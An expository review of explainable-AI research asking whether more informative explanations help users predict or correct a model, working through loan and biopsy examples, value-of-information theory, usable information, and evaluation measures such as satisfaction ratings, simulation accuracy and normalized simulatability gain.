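# Whether explanations that give users more information also help them predict or correct a model

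## The question and the terms it needs

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that develops ways to tell people why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. An explanation is anything a user sees for that purpose, such as a chart, a highlighted passage, a similar case or a written reason. Much of the work in the field is based on the expectation that users who learn more about a model will also get better at predicting what it will do and correcting its mistakes. This expectation needs testing, because a user can learn more about a model without getting better at either.

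Suppose a bank gives a loan officer a model that takes eleven facts about each applicant, such as income, the size of the loan and whether the applicant has a credit history. (*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) gave participants a loan task of this form.) For one applicant, the model recommends refusal, and the officer also sees an accurate bar chart of the inputs that mattered. The missing credit history counted most against the applicant, followed by the size of the loan, while income counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

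The officer learns something from the chart unless she had already guessed what it shows. She cannot use it to predict the recommendation for the next applicant, who has a credit history but wants to borrow twice as much, because the chart does not show how the model weighs credit history against loan size. Whether she can spot or fix a wrong recommendation depends on what else she knows. If the refused applicant has told her about ten years of repaid loans in another country, the chart is very useful, since it shows her that the refusal rests mainly on a gap in the records. If she has only the form, she cannot tell a mistaken refusal from a sound one, even with the chart.

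### Trained models and why they are hard to read

A trained model is a mathematical function that uses internal numbers to turn inputs into an output. To build the officer's model, a developer collects past applications and their outcomes, then runs a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The finished model may refuse large loans to people without a credit history, but that behaviour comes from the adjusted numbers, and nobody wrote a rule for it.

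In a small model, a person can find the reason for a decision by looking at the model itself. This is harder in a neural network, which passes the inputs through successive layers of simple arithmetic, so that the effect of one input comes to depend on the values of the others. The size of the loan may matter a great deal for someone without a credit history and hardly at all for someone who has one. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes its network for credit-card decisions as opaque, though it has only three layers. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) says that a decision in a larger system can depend on thousands or millions of factors. It also reprints a well-known example of odd behaviour, in which a change to a photograph too small for the eye to notice turned an image recogniser's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

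Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) point out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that nobody can test a system for a complex task on every case in advance, because nobody can list all the situations in which it may fail. They think a system needs explanation when the people responsible for it cannot fully specify what they want from it or what could go wrong. In their view, machines that sort mail by postal code do not need explanation, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and people trust the results.

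### Kinds of explanation

Some models can serve as their own explanation. If the bank uses a points system, it can print the weights, which are the number of points each input adds or subtracts. The officer can use these visible weights to work out any recommendation by hand.

When a model is too complicated to print, the usual substitute is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one output. The officer's bar chart is a feature attribution. For images, the scores are shown as a coloured overlay called a saliency map. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists attributions among the most common kinds of explanation and names LIME and SHAP as well-known methods for producing them. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for inputs close to the one being explained (Hase and Bansal, 2020, *Evaluating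 Explainable AI*). The result looks much like a points system's list of visible weights, but it applies to only one applicant rather than to all of them.

Examples are another kind of explanation. A prototype is a stored case that stands for a class, and the user sees the prototype most similar to the new input. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a loan officer checks an approval by looking at similar applicants whose loans were also approved. Such examples may only illustrate a decision, but in Hase and Bansal's prototype network they determine it, because the network assigns each input to the class of its nearest prototype.

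Users may also see rules, which give conditions under which the model nearly always produces the same output, and counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would have produced a different output. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared examples, attributions, rules and counterfactuals on one loan task.

Language models, which are networks trained to produce text, have introduced two more kinds of explanation. A self-explanation is the model's own written account of why it answered as it did. It is easy to read but can be wrong. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) raises this problem for chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out, which may be perfectly comprehensible and still not match the model's internal logic. An activation-reading tool takes the activations, the numbers that the network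 computes between input and output, and turns them into descriptions that a person can read. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates explainability, which is for ordinary people and mostly nontechnical, from interpretability, which is for scientists and often quite technical. Activation-reading tools come from interpretability and mostly serve researchers.

### Predicting, correcting and the mental model

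Predicting a model means anticipating its output, whether the output is right or wrong. Someone who foresees that the model will refuse a qualified applicant has predicted it correctly. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a simulation test in which a person has to reproduce the model's output regardless of the true answer.

Correcting a model can mean overriding a wrong output or repairing the model so that it stops making the mistake. The officer overrides the model by approving a loan that it recommended refusing. A developer might repair it by filling the gap in the records and training it again. To override well, the officer needs a standard of what is right that does not come from the model. The developer, usually without having seen the applicant, needs that standard too and must also work out which change would produce the output she wants. Officers rarely have the means to do this.

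*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* calls for users to be able both to predict how a different situation would have changed the system's behaviour and to control it. Neither ability guarantees the other. An officer who has seen five hundred recommendations may predict the next one quite well without any explanation, yet have no idea whether the refusals are justified. The officer who knew about the foreign loans could override one refusal and still be unable to predict the next.

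This distinction matters when interpreting experiments. In both loan studies mentioned above, participants decide whether to grant the loan, and in the conditions with assistance they also see the model's output. A participant who decides well with that assistance has shown that she can use the model's advice, but not that she could have predicted it.

A user's mental model is her own picture of how the machine-learning model behaves, and whatever she takes from an explanation goes into it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines the term in nearly the same way, as the user's understanding of the system. Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say, draw or predict, and these signs do not always agree. Hoffman and colleagues cite St-Cyr and Burns (2002), who found that people who drew more adequate diagrams of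 a system did not predict it better. They also cite Berry and Broadbent (1984), who found that people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. In a 2026 study by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted a simulated classifier accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used.

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) calls "knowing that" comprehension and "knowing how" enabledness, and each can be shallow or deep. One of its examples is a short program that prints a counting song about bottles, starting from 99. A reader with shallow comprehension knows that the program repeats some lines while the counter is above zero. A reader with deep comprehension may notice that it will eventually print "1 bottles". Rearranging the program to prevent this takes deep enabledness.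 In the terms of the loan case, noticing the error is enough to override an output, and rearranging the program is a repair. Buschmeier and colleagues expect comprehension and enabledness to strengthen each other, and they expect complex actions to usually require some comprehension. Their article is conceptual and does not measure how often one leads to the other.

### Three levels of evaluation and an untested assumption

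In 2017, researchers had no agreed way to test explanations. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared that a class of models, such as short lists of rules, was interpretable and then looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that year that both approaches relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting evaluations into three levels.

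Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing real tasks. It gives the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive kind of evaluation. For example, loan officers would decide on actual applications, and researchers would count how many of the model's errors the officers caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human helps with the same task.

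Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. They might pick the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy for quality, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions or how closely it matches what actually drives the output (its correctness, which other authors call faithfulness or fidelity). Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question. They listed the question of which proxies suit which real tasks as an open problem.

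Most of the field went on to use the stand-ins without the experiments. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those actually included one, which is 0.7 percent of the total. This figure is rough, because the search would miss papers that describe a user study only in the body of the text, but Suh and colleagues note that even if they were off by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7 percent. A bigger problem for the present question is that many of the 128 studies measured little more than whether participants found the method explainable, which is not evidence that they could predict or correct a model.

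What fills the gap is an assumption, that a more informative explanation makes a more capable user. It is a reasonable one to start from. If a system can explain its reasoning, then a person can check whether the reasoning is sound, and this is how Doshi-Velez and Kim account for the appeal of interpretability in the first place. Hoffman and colleagues set out a version of it explicitly as a hypothesis: good explanations that satisfy users give them a good mental model, and a good mental model lets them perform well and trust the system to the right degree. They also warned that the connection between the mental model and performance is not to be taken for granted. Written out for prediction and correction, the assumption is a chain:

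accurate explanation → informed user → better prediction → better correction

Each arrow can fail while the others hold. An accurate explanation leaves the user no better informed if she already knew its content or misreads it, for example by taking the chart for one applicant as the bank's general rule. How much an explanation could tell an ideal reader can be calculated as its value of information. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) says that interactive explanations offer richer information but do not guarantee understanding. It attributes this partly to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe that they understand a system in more detail than they do.

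Baer and colleagues tested whether accurate explanations help users predict a model. In their view, a large literature covers whether explanations reflect the model, but very little of it covers whether that accuracy helps users. They had 200 people predict a simulated classifier from highlighted stretches of a curve. The 51 participants whose highlighting was entirely correct averaged 69 percent, where guessing gives 50. Accurate information therefore helped, but not everyone, since some of these participants stayed close to 50 percent.

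The older evidence for the last arrow is mixed. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) cites some studies in which a proper mental model improved people's performance with a system and others in which it did not, although the two generally correlate. Performance is broader than correction, since a user can perform well by always following a good model's advice. Correction also doesn't require prediction, because if a single explanation shows that a decision rests on an obvious error in the data, the officer can override it without being able to say what the model will do with anyone else.

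## What it means for an explanation to give information

An explanation gives a user information if it rules out something she thought possible, or makes it seem less likely. Researchers can measure the amount of information by how much uncertainty the explanation removes, or by how much it helps with a task. These measures can give different results, because what a user learns about a model may not affect any decision she has to make.

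### Uncertainty in bits

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when the applicant's income is at least T, where incomes are whole numbers from 1 to 8. The loan officer knows this rule but not the value of T, which she thinks is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. She has to predict the model's decisions for eight applicants, one at each income.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the possibilities. The officer would need three of them to narrow eight values of T to one, so her uncertainty is 3 bits (log₂ 8 = 3). If a colleague tells her whether T is odd or even, four values remain and her uncertainty falls to 2 bits (log₂ 4 = 2), so she has gained one bit. She would also gain one bit if the colleague instead told her whether T is at most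 4, because four values would again remain.

The model approves an applicant with an income of 3 if T is 1, 2 or 3, which has a probability of 3/8. The officer should therefore predict refusal, and she will be right with a probability of 5/8. The table gives her best chance of predicting correctly at each income, in eighths.

| What she knows about T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
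| Nothing | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 48/64 = 75% |
| T is odd | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 48/64 = 75% |
| T is even | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 48/64 = 75% |
| T is at most 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 56/64 = 87.5% |
| T is above 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 56/64 = 87.5% |

Learning whether T is odd or even leaves her at 75 percent either way, while learning whether T is at most 4 takes her to 87.5 percent.

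This is because the odd-or-even answer never gives her a reason to change a prediction. Before she hears anything, her best plan is to predict refusal for incomes up to 4 and approval from 5 upwards. Whether she then learns that T is odd or even, no other plan does better. But if she learns that T is at most 4, she should switch to predicting approval for an income of 3, and if she learns that T is above 4, she should switch to predicting refusal for an income of 5. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) describes the general pattern. When someone chooses among a limited number of actions, each action is best for a range of beliefs, and information that leaves her beliefs inside that range is worthless to her.

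Bits about the model's decisions come closer to measuring what the officer needs than bits about T do. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) measures an explanation by how much information it adds about the prediction, given what the user already knows. In the loan example, the officer already knows each applicant's income. Learning whether T is odd or even reduces her uncertainty about a decision by only about 0.05 bits on average, while learning whether T is at most 4 reduces it by about 0.37 bits.

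The odd-or-even answer gives her 0.05 bits but doesn't improve her accuracy. It would help her a little if she had to state probabilities. For an applicant with an income of 5, she could replace an estimate of 62.5 percent with 75 percent if T is odd or 50 percent if T is even. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Bits are valid in this sense because they equal the gain of someone who states probabilities and is scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true outcome. An officer who can only say "approve" or "refuse" needs a measure that fits that decision instead.

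### Value for a task

Decision analysts have long measured information by how much it benefits the person deciding. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer (1959) for a version measured in money and Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) for one measured in expected utility, which reflects how much the person cares about each outcome. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025, revised 2026) applies this approach to explanations.

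Their framework starts from a decision task, which has four parts:

- the actions open to the user
- the possible states of the world, one of which is true but unknown to her
- a utility function, which scores each action in each state
- the probability of each state before she learns anything

In the loan example, the officer's possible actions are to predict approval or to predict refusal. The state is the model's actual decision, and she scores 1 if her prediction matches it and 0 otherwise.

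Anything she sees before acting is a signal. To find out what a signal is worth, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often every signal occurs together with every state. This reasoner sees the signal, updates the probabilities of the states by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The average score that results is the rational benchmark, R(signal). The average score of an ideal reasoner who sees no signal is the baseline, R(∅). The value of information is the difference:

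value of a signal = R(signal) − R(∅)

If the user already has another signal, that signal's benchmark replaces the baseline. The officer already knows the incomes, which have a benchmark of 0.75. Learning whether T is at most 4 is therefore worth 0.875 − 0.75 = 0.125 to her, and learning whether T is odd or even is worth 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.

No user with the same signals can beat the benchmark on average, but many will do worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which uses a similar definition, notes that people may misinterpret an AI system's output or give it too much or too little weight.

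### Theoretic, human-complementary and behavioral value

Guo and colleagues illustrate their framework with a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. If she orders one, she scores 1 when the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. If she doesn't, she scores 0.5 either way. An ideal physician would therefore order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above one half. The data come from a large hospital database with chest X-rays. The disease is cardiac dysfunction, which Guo and colleagues inferred from blood tests and the model predicts from the X-ray.

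Guo and colleagues define the theoretic value of explanation as the gap in performance between an ideal physician who has all the information about each patient and one who knows only how common the disease is. If X is the patient's information, this gap is R(X) − R(∅), which came to about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline. It is an upper limit on how much any explanation could help, whatever its content, because an explanation can at best help the physician use everything in the X-ray and records. Guo and colleagues recommend checking this value first, because no explanation can help much with a task where distinguishing between patients barely matters.

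They then measured how much of this value each of four explanations holds for a reader who sees nothing else: LIME scores, SHAP scores, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with a different prediction. The similar patients held more than the LIME and SHAP scores, but all four fell well short of 0.12, so even a reader with the best of them would still have to look at the X-ray. An explanation that holds little by itself may still be useful. For example, telling a physician that the model is often wrong gives her no information about any one patient, but it can lead her to rely more on her own knowledge.

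The 0.12 is also less exact than it looks because it depends partly on how Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases. No two X-rays are identical, so without groups, a reasoner could treat each one as unique, match it to its recorded outcome and score perfectly.

The human-complementary value is what remains after subtracting what people already know. To calculate it, Guo and colleagues give the ideal reasoner the decisions that people make without the explanation, then subtract the benchmark for that signal from R(X). In the biopsy example, the result was again about 0.12. However, no physicians took part, and Guo and colleagues generated the "human" decisions by applying fixed rules to radiology reports. Subtracting the benchmark for these decisions hardly changed the result, so the decisions alone must have contained very little useful information about the disease. Real physicians' decisions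 might contain more, which would leave less for an explanation to add.

A physician may also know things missing from X, as the loan officer did when an applicant told her about ten years of repaid loans abroad. In that case R(X) is no longer an upper limit, so Guo and colleagues add the human decisions to X before computing R(X). *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which develops a related measure, found that people improved more with a model whose predictions contained more information they had not already used.

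The behavioral value is the average score of people who have the explanation minus that of people who don't, ideally with explanations assigned at random. Guo and colleagues computed it using data from two earlier studies. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and their judgments without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, although random highlights contain no information about a review. A positive behavioral value therefore doesn't prove that people used the information in an explanation.

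In the other study, participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, which most people can do without help. The explanations had almost no human-complementary value by themselves, and the behavioral values were close to zero. For beer reviews, giving reasons for both answers lowered accuracy by 2 points (confidence interval 1 to 3).

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

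According to Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1, an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction. The argument has three premises:

- The user already has the input and the prediction.
- A fixed procedure computes the explanation from the input and the prediction, and from nothing else.
- The user is an ideal reasoner, who knows how inputs, predictions and explanations go together with the states, and who can draw every conclusion from them at no cost.

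Therefore, R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction). Such a user could write the explanation herself before seeing it, so she learns nothing new from it.

The formal proof rests on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Signal B is a garbling of signal A if someone could produce B from A without knowing the true state, whether by summarising A, discarding parts of it or adding random noise. A blurred copy of an X-ray is a garbling of the X-ray. Blackwell proved that A is at least as valuable as B in every decision task if and only if B is a garbling of A. An explanation computed from the input and the prediction is a garbling of them, so adding it cannot raise the benchmark. It cannot lower the benchmark either, because an ideal reasoner can ignore it.

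Blackwell's theorem also clarifies what it could mean for one explanation to be more informative than another regardless of the task. The exact value of T is at least as useful as the odd-or-even answer for every task, since anyone who knows T can work out whether it is odd. But knowing whether T is at most 4 doesn't tell you whether it is odd, or vice versa. Neither answer is a garbling of the other, so which is more useful depends on the task. The officer should prefer to hear whether T is at most 4, while someone betting on whether T is odd should prefer the odd-or-even answer. Most pairs of signals also can't be ranked without specifying the task.

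Guo and colleagues do not conclude that explanations are useless. The same reasoning implies that the prediction is worthless too if the user has all the information the model used. An ideal physician with the X-ray would have no use for a model's risk score, since she could extract everything from the image that the model could. Real physicians may well benefit from the score, and they may benefit from an explanation for the same reason. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) had already noted that explanations would not change a rational decision-maker's action. The proof adds a precise list of the conditions under which this is true. An explanation can be useful only if at least one of them does not hold.

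The simplest way an explanation can give a user information is by showing her part of the input she hasn't seen. If a loan officer sees only a summary of an application, a chart of the inputs that mattered may tell her about a missed payment that the summary left out. Most experiments show participants the full input, though, so an explanation must help them in some other way.

### What users cannot extract from the input

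No real user can extract everything that an input contains. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds this limit into the definition of information. In its example, an army intercepts encrypted messages. The messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans by Shannon's standard measure, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but practically none that anyone else can use.

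Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a predictive family, written V, which is the set of prediction rules that the user is able to apply. Each rule turns what she sees into probabilities for the thing she wants to predict, Y. A rule's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so a confident mistake costs the most. The V-entropy of Y is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the family can achieve. The usable information in a signal X is the amount by which seeing X lowers it:

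usable information from X to Y = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's measure.

An explanation can give a user more usable information even when an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from it. Suppose another model approves a loan when the applicant's income is at least as large as the loan. Both are whole numbers from 1 to 4, and all sixteen combinations are equally likely. The officer knows the rule but has time to take in only one number per application. She can predict 12 of the 16 decisions by looking only at incomes or only at loans. If the screen also shows the income minus the loan, she can predict all 16 from that number alone, since the model approves whenever it is zero or more. An ideal reasoner gains nothing from the added number, as Proposition 1 requires, because it was computed from two numbers already on the screen. For the officer,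 though, the usable information about a decision rises from about 0.30 bits to 0.95.

Xu and colleagues point out that computation can thus create usable information. By contrast, under the data processing inequality, processing a signal can't increase the Shannon information it contains about something else. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction for neural networks, whose internal numbers may contain plenty of information in a form that a simpler model can't use. It also uses a conditional version of usable information, which measures how much a signal adds for a limited user who already has another signal. This is the right measure for an explanation given along with the input.

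Usable information assumes that a user applies the best rule in the family of rules she can use, but a real user may not have found that rule. In the 2026 study by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted little better than chance even though their highlighting was entirely correct. Either they could not use the right rule or they never found it. The theory does not distinguish between these cases, which need different remedies.

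Xu and colleagues also assume that extra information does no harm. They require that a user can always ignore what she sees and predict as she would have without it, a condition they call optional ignorance, so usable information can never be negative. The participants who judged beer reviews less accurately after seeing reasons for both answers did not fit this assumption.

A more practical problem is specifying the family. Xu and colleagues show that usable information can be estimated reliably from data if the family is not too complex. This works when the "user" is a known type of program, but nobody has a list of the rules that a loan officer can apply, and the list may grow as she learns from explanations. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) comes closer to this kind of learning. It proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data,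 leaving out whatever looks random to that observer. But the measure is meant to help developers choose training data for machine-learning systems, not to describe human learners.

Guo and colleagues describe some types of imperfect user. A misinformed user sees something like a blurred version of the input, and an explanation may help her by making a relevant feature clearer. A misoptimizing user has the right beliefs but chooses erratically, and highlighted inputs may help her check whether the model relied on what she would have relied on. These types are theoretical, and experiments are needed to find out which of them resembles the users of a given system.

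### Learning about the model itself

Proposition 1 also assumes that the explanation depends only on the input and the prediction, when it also depends on the model. This makes no difference to a user who already knows the model, since she could still produce the explanation herself. But a user who wants to predict a model usually does not know it, so she can learn something from an explanation that she could not work out from the input and the prediction.

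In the loan example, suppose the officer sees that the model approved an applicant with an income of 5. She can infer that T is between 1 and 5. Her chances of predicting correctly at incomes 1 to 4 are now 4/5, 3/5, 3/5 and 4/5, and she is certain about incomes 5 to 8, so her accuracy is 6.8/8 = 85 percent. A counterfactual explanation then tells her that the nearest income at which the model would have refused is 3. T must therefore be 4, and she can predict every decision. She could not have worked this out from the approval alone, because all five remaining values of T lead to the same approval but to different explanations.

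Feature attributions can be just as revealing. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied explanations that show the gradient, which is how much the output would change with a small change in each input. In a linear model, such as a points system, the gradient is the list of weights, so explaining one decision reveals the weights used for all of them. The officer's bar chart told her little about the next applicant because her model was a network rather than a linear model.

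Reconstructing a neural network takes more explanations, but not always many. Milli and colleagues proved that for a network with one hidden layer of h units, the number of gradients needed grows roughly in proportion to h log h, regardless of how many inputs the network has. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that in one of their experiments 10 gradients were enough to build a copy of an image classifier with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the predicted label. With larger networks and a lower target for accuracy, gradients still cut the number of queries by about a factor of ten. In these experiments, an algorithm reconstructed the model, often from inputs it had chosen for the purpose. The results show that explanations can contain a lot of information about a model, but they don't show how much of it a person could use.

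Guo and colleagues' framework can handle this situation if the unknown state is a fact about the model. In one demonstration, the task was to judge whether a small language model had learned from toxic comments. The signals were an input text, the model's continuation and descriptions of features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into patterns. An ideal reasoner could get nearly all the available value from the three most important features. Qwen3-14B, the language model that Guo and colleagues used in place of human auditors, used little of this information. Its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five.

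*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formally proves that learning about a model does not by itself help a user correct it. An explanation derived only from the model can improve a user's predictions of its output. But once she can see the output, such an explanation cannot improve her knowledge of the right answer or of the model's mistakes unless she contributes some knowledge of the task.

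Their example is an alien who knows no human language and watches a model sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that this string of symbols leads the model to answer "sports". He can use this to predict the model's answers, but he can't tell whether "sports" is correct. A software developer who sees the same highlight knows what basketball is, and can recognise a mistake if the text is about a company that makes basketballs.

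Even a low confidence score suggests a mistake only to a user who has reason to think that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. To establish that, someone has to compare the model's outputs with the right answers. Chen and colleagues recommend including the results of such comparisons in the explanation. For a model that spots deceptive hotel reviews, for example, the explanation could include how often the model is right when "Chicago" is among the words that mattered most. Even a user with no intuition about why "Chicago" should matter would then know how far to rely on that prediction.

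## How to measure whether a user understands a model better

The value of information shows how much an ideal reasoner could get from an explanation. To find out what a real user got from it, researchers need to measure something about her. Satisfaction ratings measure whether she liked the explanation, simulation tests measure whether she can predict the model, and override rates measure whether she can correct it. Measures of correctness apply only to the explanation, and like the other three, they can give a good result for a bad reason.

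### Satisfaction ratings

The cheapest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask the people who saw it. In their 2020 study, Hase and Bansal asked participants, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the score is the average:

satisfaction = sum of the ratings ÷ number of ratings

A rating records the user's impression, which can be wrong. The loan officer might give her bar chart a 6 because it shows the missing credit history, which she would have looked at herself. She would give the same 6 if the chart were inaccurate and the model had refused the applicant because of his postcode. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) make this point about highlighted text in *Evaluating Explanations*. People can judge whether the highlights match their own idea of what matters, but they can't easily tell whether the highlighted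 words produced the output.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants who rated an explanation higher also predicted the model better. For movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For records of people's incomes, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. These ranges don't rule out a modest relationship, so the ratings may have some value, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two explanations.

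People may also like an explanation for a reason that has little to do with understanding. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) collected 902 crowdworker ratings of written explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether a reader could work out the model's answer from the explanation without seeing the question.

### Correctness of the explanation

Researchers can test an explanation's correctness without involving any users, by changing the input and watching the output. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, do this for feature attributions on text with two measures:

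comprehensiveness = share of cases in which the output changes when the top k words are removed

sufficiency = share of cases in which the output stays the same when only the top k words are kept

Suppose a model classifies "a slow but charming film" as positive, and the attribution ranks "charming" first. If the model switches to negative without that word, the case counts towards comprehensiveness at k = 1. If it still outputs "positive" when "charming" is the only word left, the case also counts towards sufficiency. Sun and colleagues average both measures over different values of k, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

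An explanation can score well on both measures and still teach very little. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven attribution methods on similar measures, which use the size of the change in the model's score, and LIME came first on both. They then tested how well other models learned to predict the original model from each kind of attribution, and LIME was among the least effective. They attribute LIME's high scores to the way it fits its weights to altered copies of a sentence, which resemble the sentences with missing words that the correctness measures use. Across all the methods, agreement between the two kinds of ranking was moderate, at 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

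Removing words also creates sentences unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change because the sentence is strange rather than because the missing word was important. Even with a perfect score, we wouldn't know whether anyone can use the explanation, as the results of Baer and colleagues show.

### Simulation accuracy

In a forward simulation test, the user sees new inputs and predicts the model's output for each:

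simulation accuracy = number of outputs predicted correctly ÷ number of test inputs

Someone who knows the subject can do well on this test without knowing anything about the model. The classifier that Pruthi and colleagues used labeled 93.5 percent of movie reviews correctly. A reader who judged every review correctly and assumed that the model would agree with her would score 93.5 percent.

A low score can also mislead. Hase and Bansal showed participants 16 examples of the model's behaviour and took the examples away before the test. Some participants reported difficulty remembering what they had learned, though they may have understood the explanations well enough when they read them.

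In a counterfactual simulation test, the user sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. For example, the officer sees that the model refused an applicant, then predicts whether it would still refuse him if he asked for half as much. The formula is the same, but this test comes closer to measuring whether she knows which changes to the input affect the model's output.

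If most changes to the input leave the model's output the same, a user can score well by always answering "same as before". Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing changes that left the output the same half of the time.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains other ways the choice of changes matters. If researchers change only one thing at a time, they can't test whether an explanation conveys how several inputs work together. If they let a program edit the text freely, it may produce nonsense. One of Hase and Bansal's altered reviews reads "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal argue that users should be able to predict the model's response even to such text, but success on these items may be poor evidence of how well a user would do on ordinary reviews.

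A changed input can also be too far from the original. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The user then has to predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation. Mayne and colleagues avoid these problems by using pairs of real records, such as two heart patients, that differ in at most two features.

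### Simulatability gain and NSG

Simulation accuracy by itself doesn't show what the explanation contributed, because the user might have predicted just as well without it. The simulatability gain is the difference:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A user who already predicts 95 percent of outputs can gain at most 5 points, while a user who starts at 50 percent can gain 50. An explanation may therefore look weak only because the task was easy. Mayne and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain:

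NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose one explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 84 percent and another raises it from 50 to 60 percent. Their gains are 4 and 10 points, but their NSG is the same:

(0.84 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.2

(0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2

Each explanation eliminated one in five of the wrong predictions, but one user still mispredicts 16 of every 100 outputs and the other mispredicts 40. Reports of an NSG should therefore always include the two accuracies used to calculate it.

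An NSG of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means that it made no difference overall, and a negative value means that it made predictions less accurate. NSG has no fixed lower limit; a fall in accuracy from 90 to 70 percent, for instance, gives −2. For reference, Mayne and colleagues obtained values between 0.11 and 0.37 when 18 language models explained their own answers.

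NSG becomes unreliable when the baseline is high, because it divides by the gap between the baseline and 100 percent. In a test with 100 items and a baseline of 50 percent, one extra correct prediction adds 0.02 to NSG. If the baseline is 98 percent, it adds 0.5, so a single lucky guess can make an explanation look excellent.

Averages can also hide harm. If an explanation corrects ten predictions and makes ten others wrong, both the gain and the NSG are zero, just as they would be if everyone had ignored the explanation. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as simulators and separately counted the cases in which all five predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

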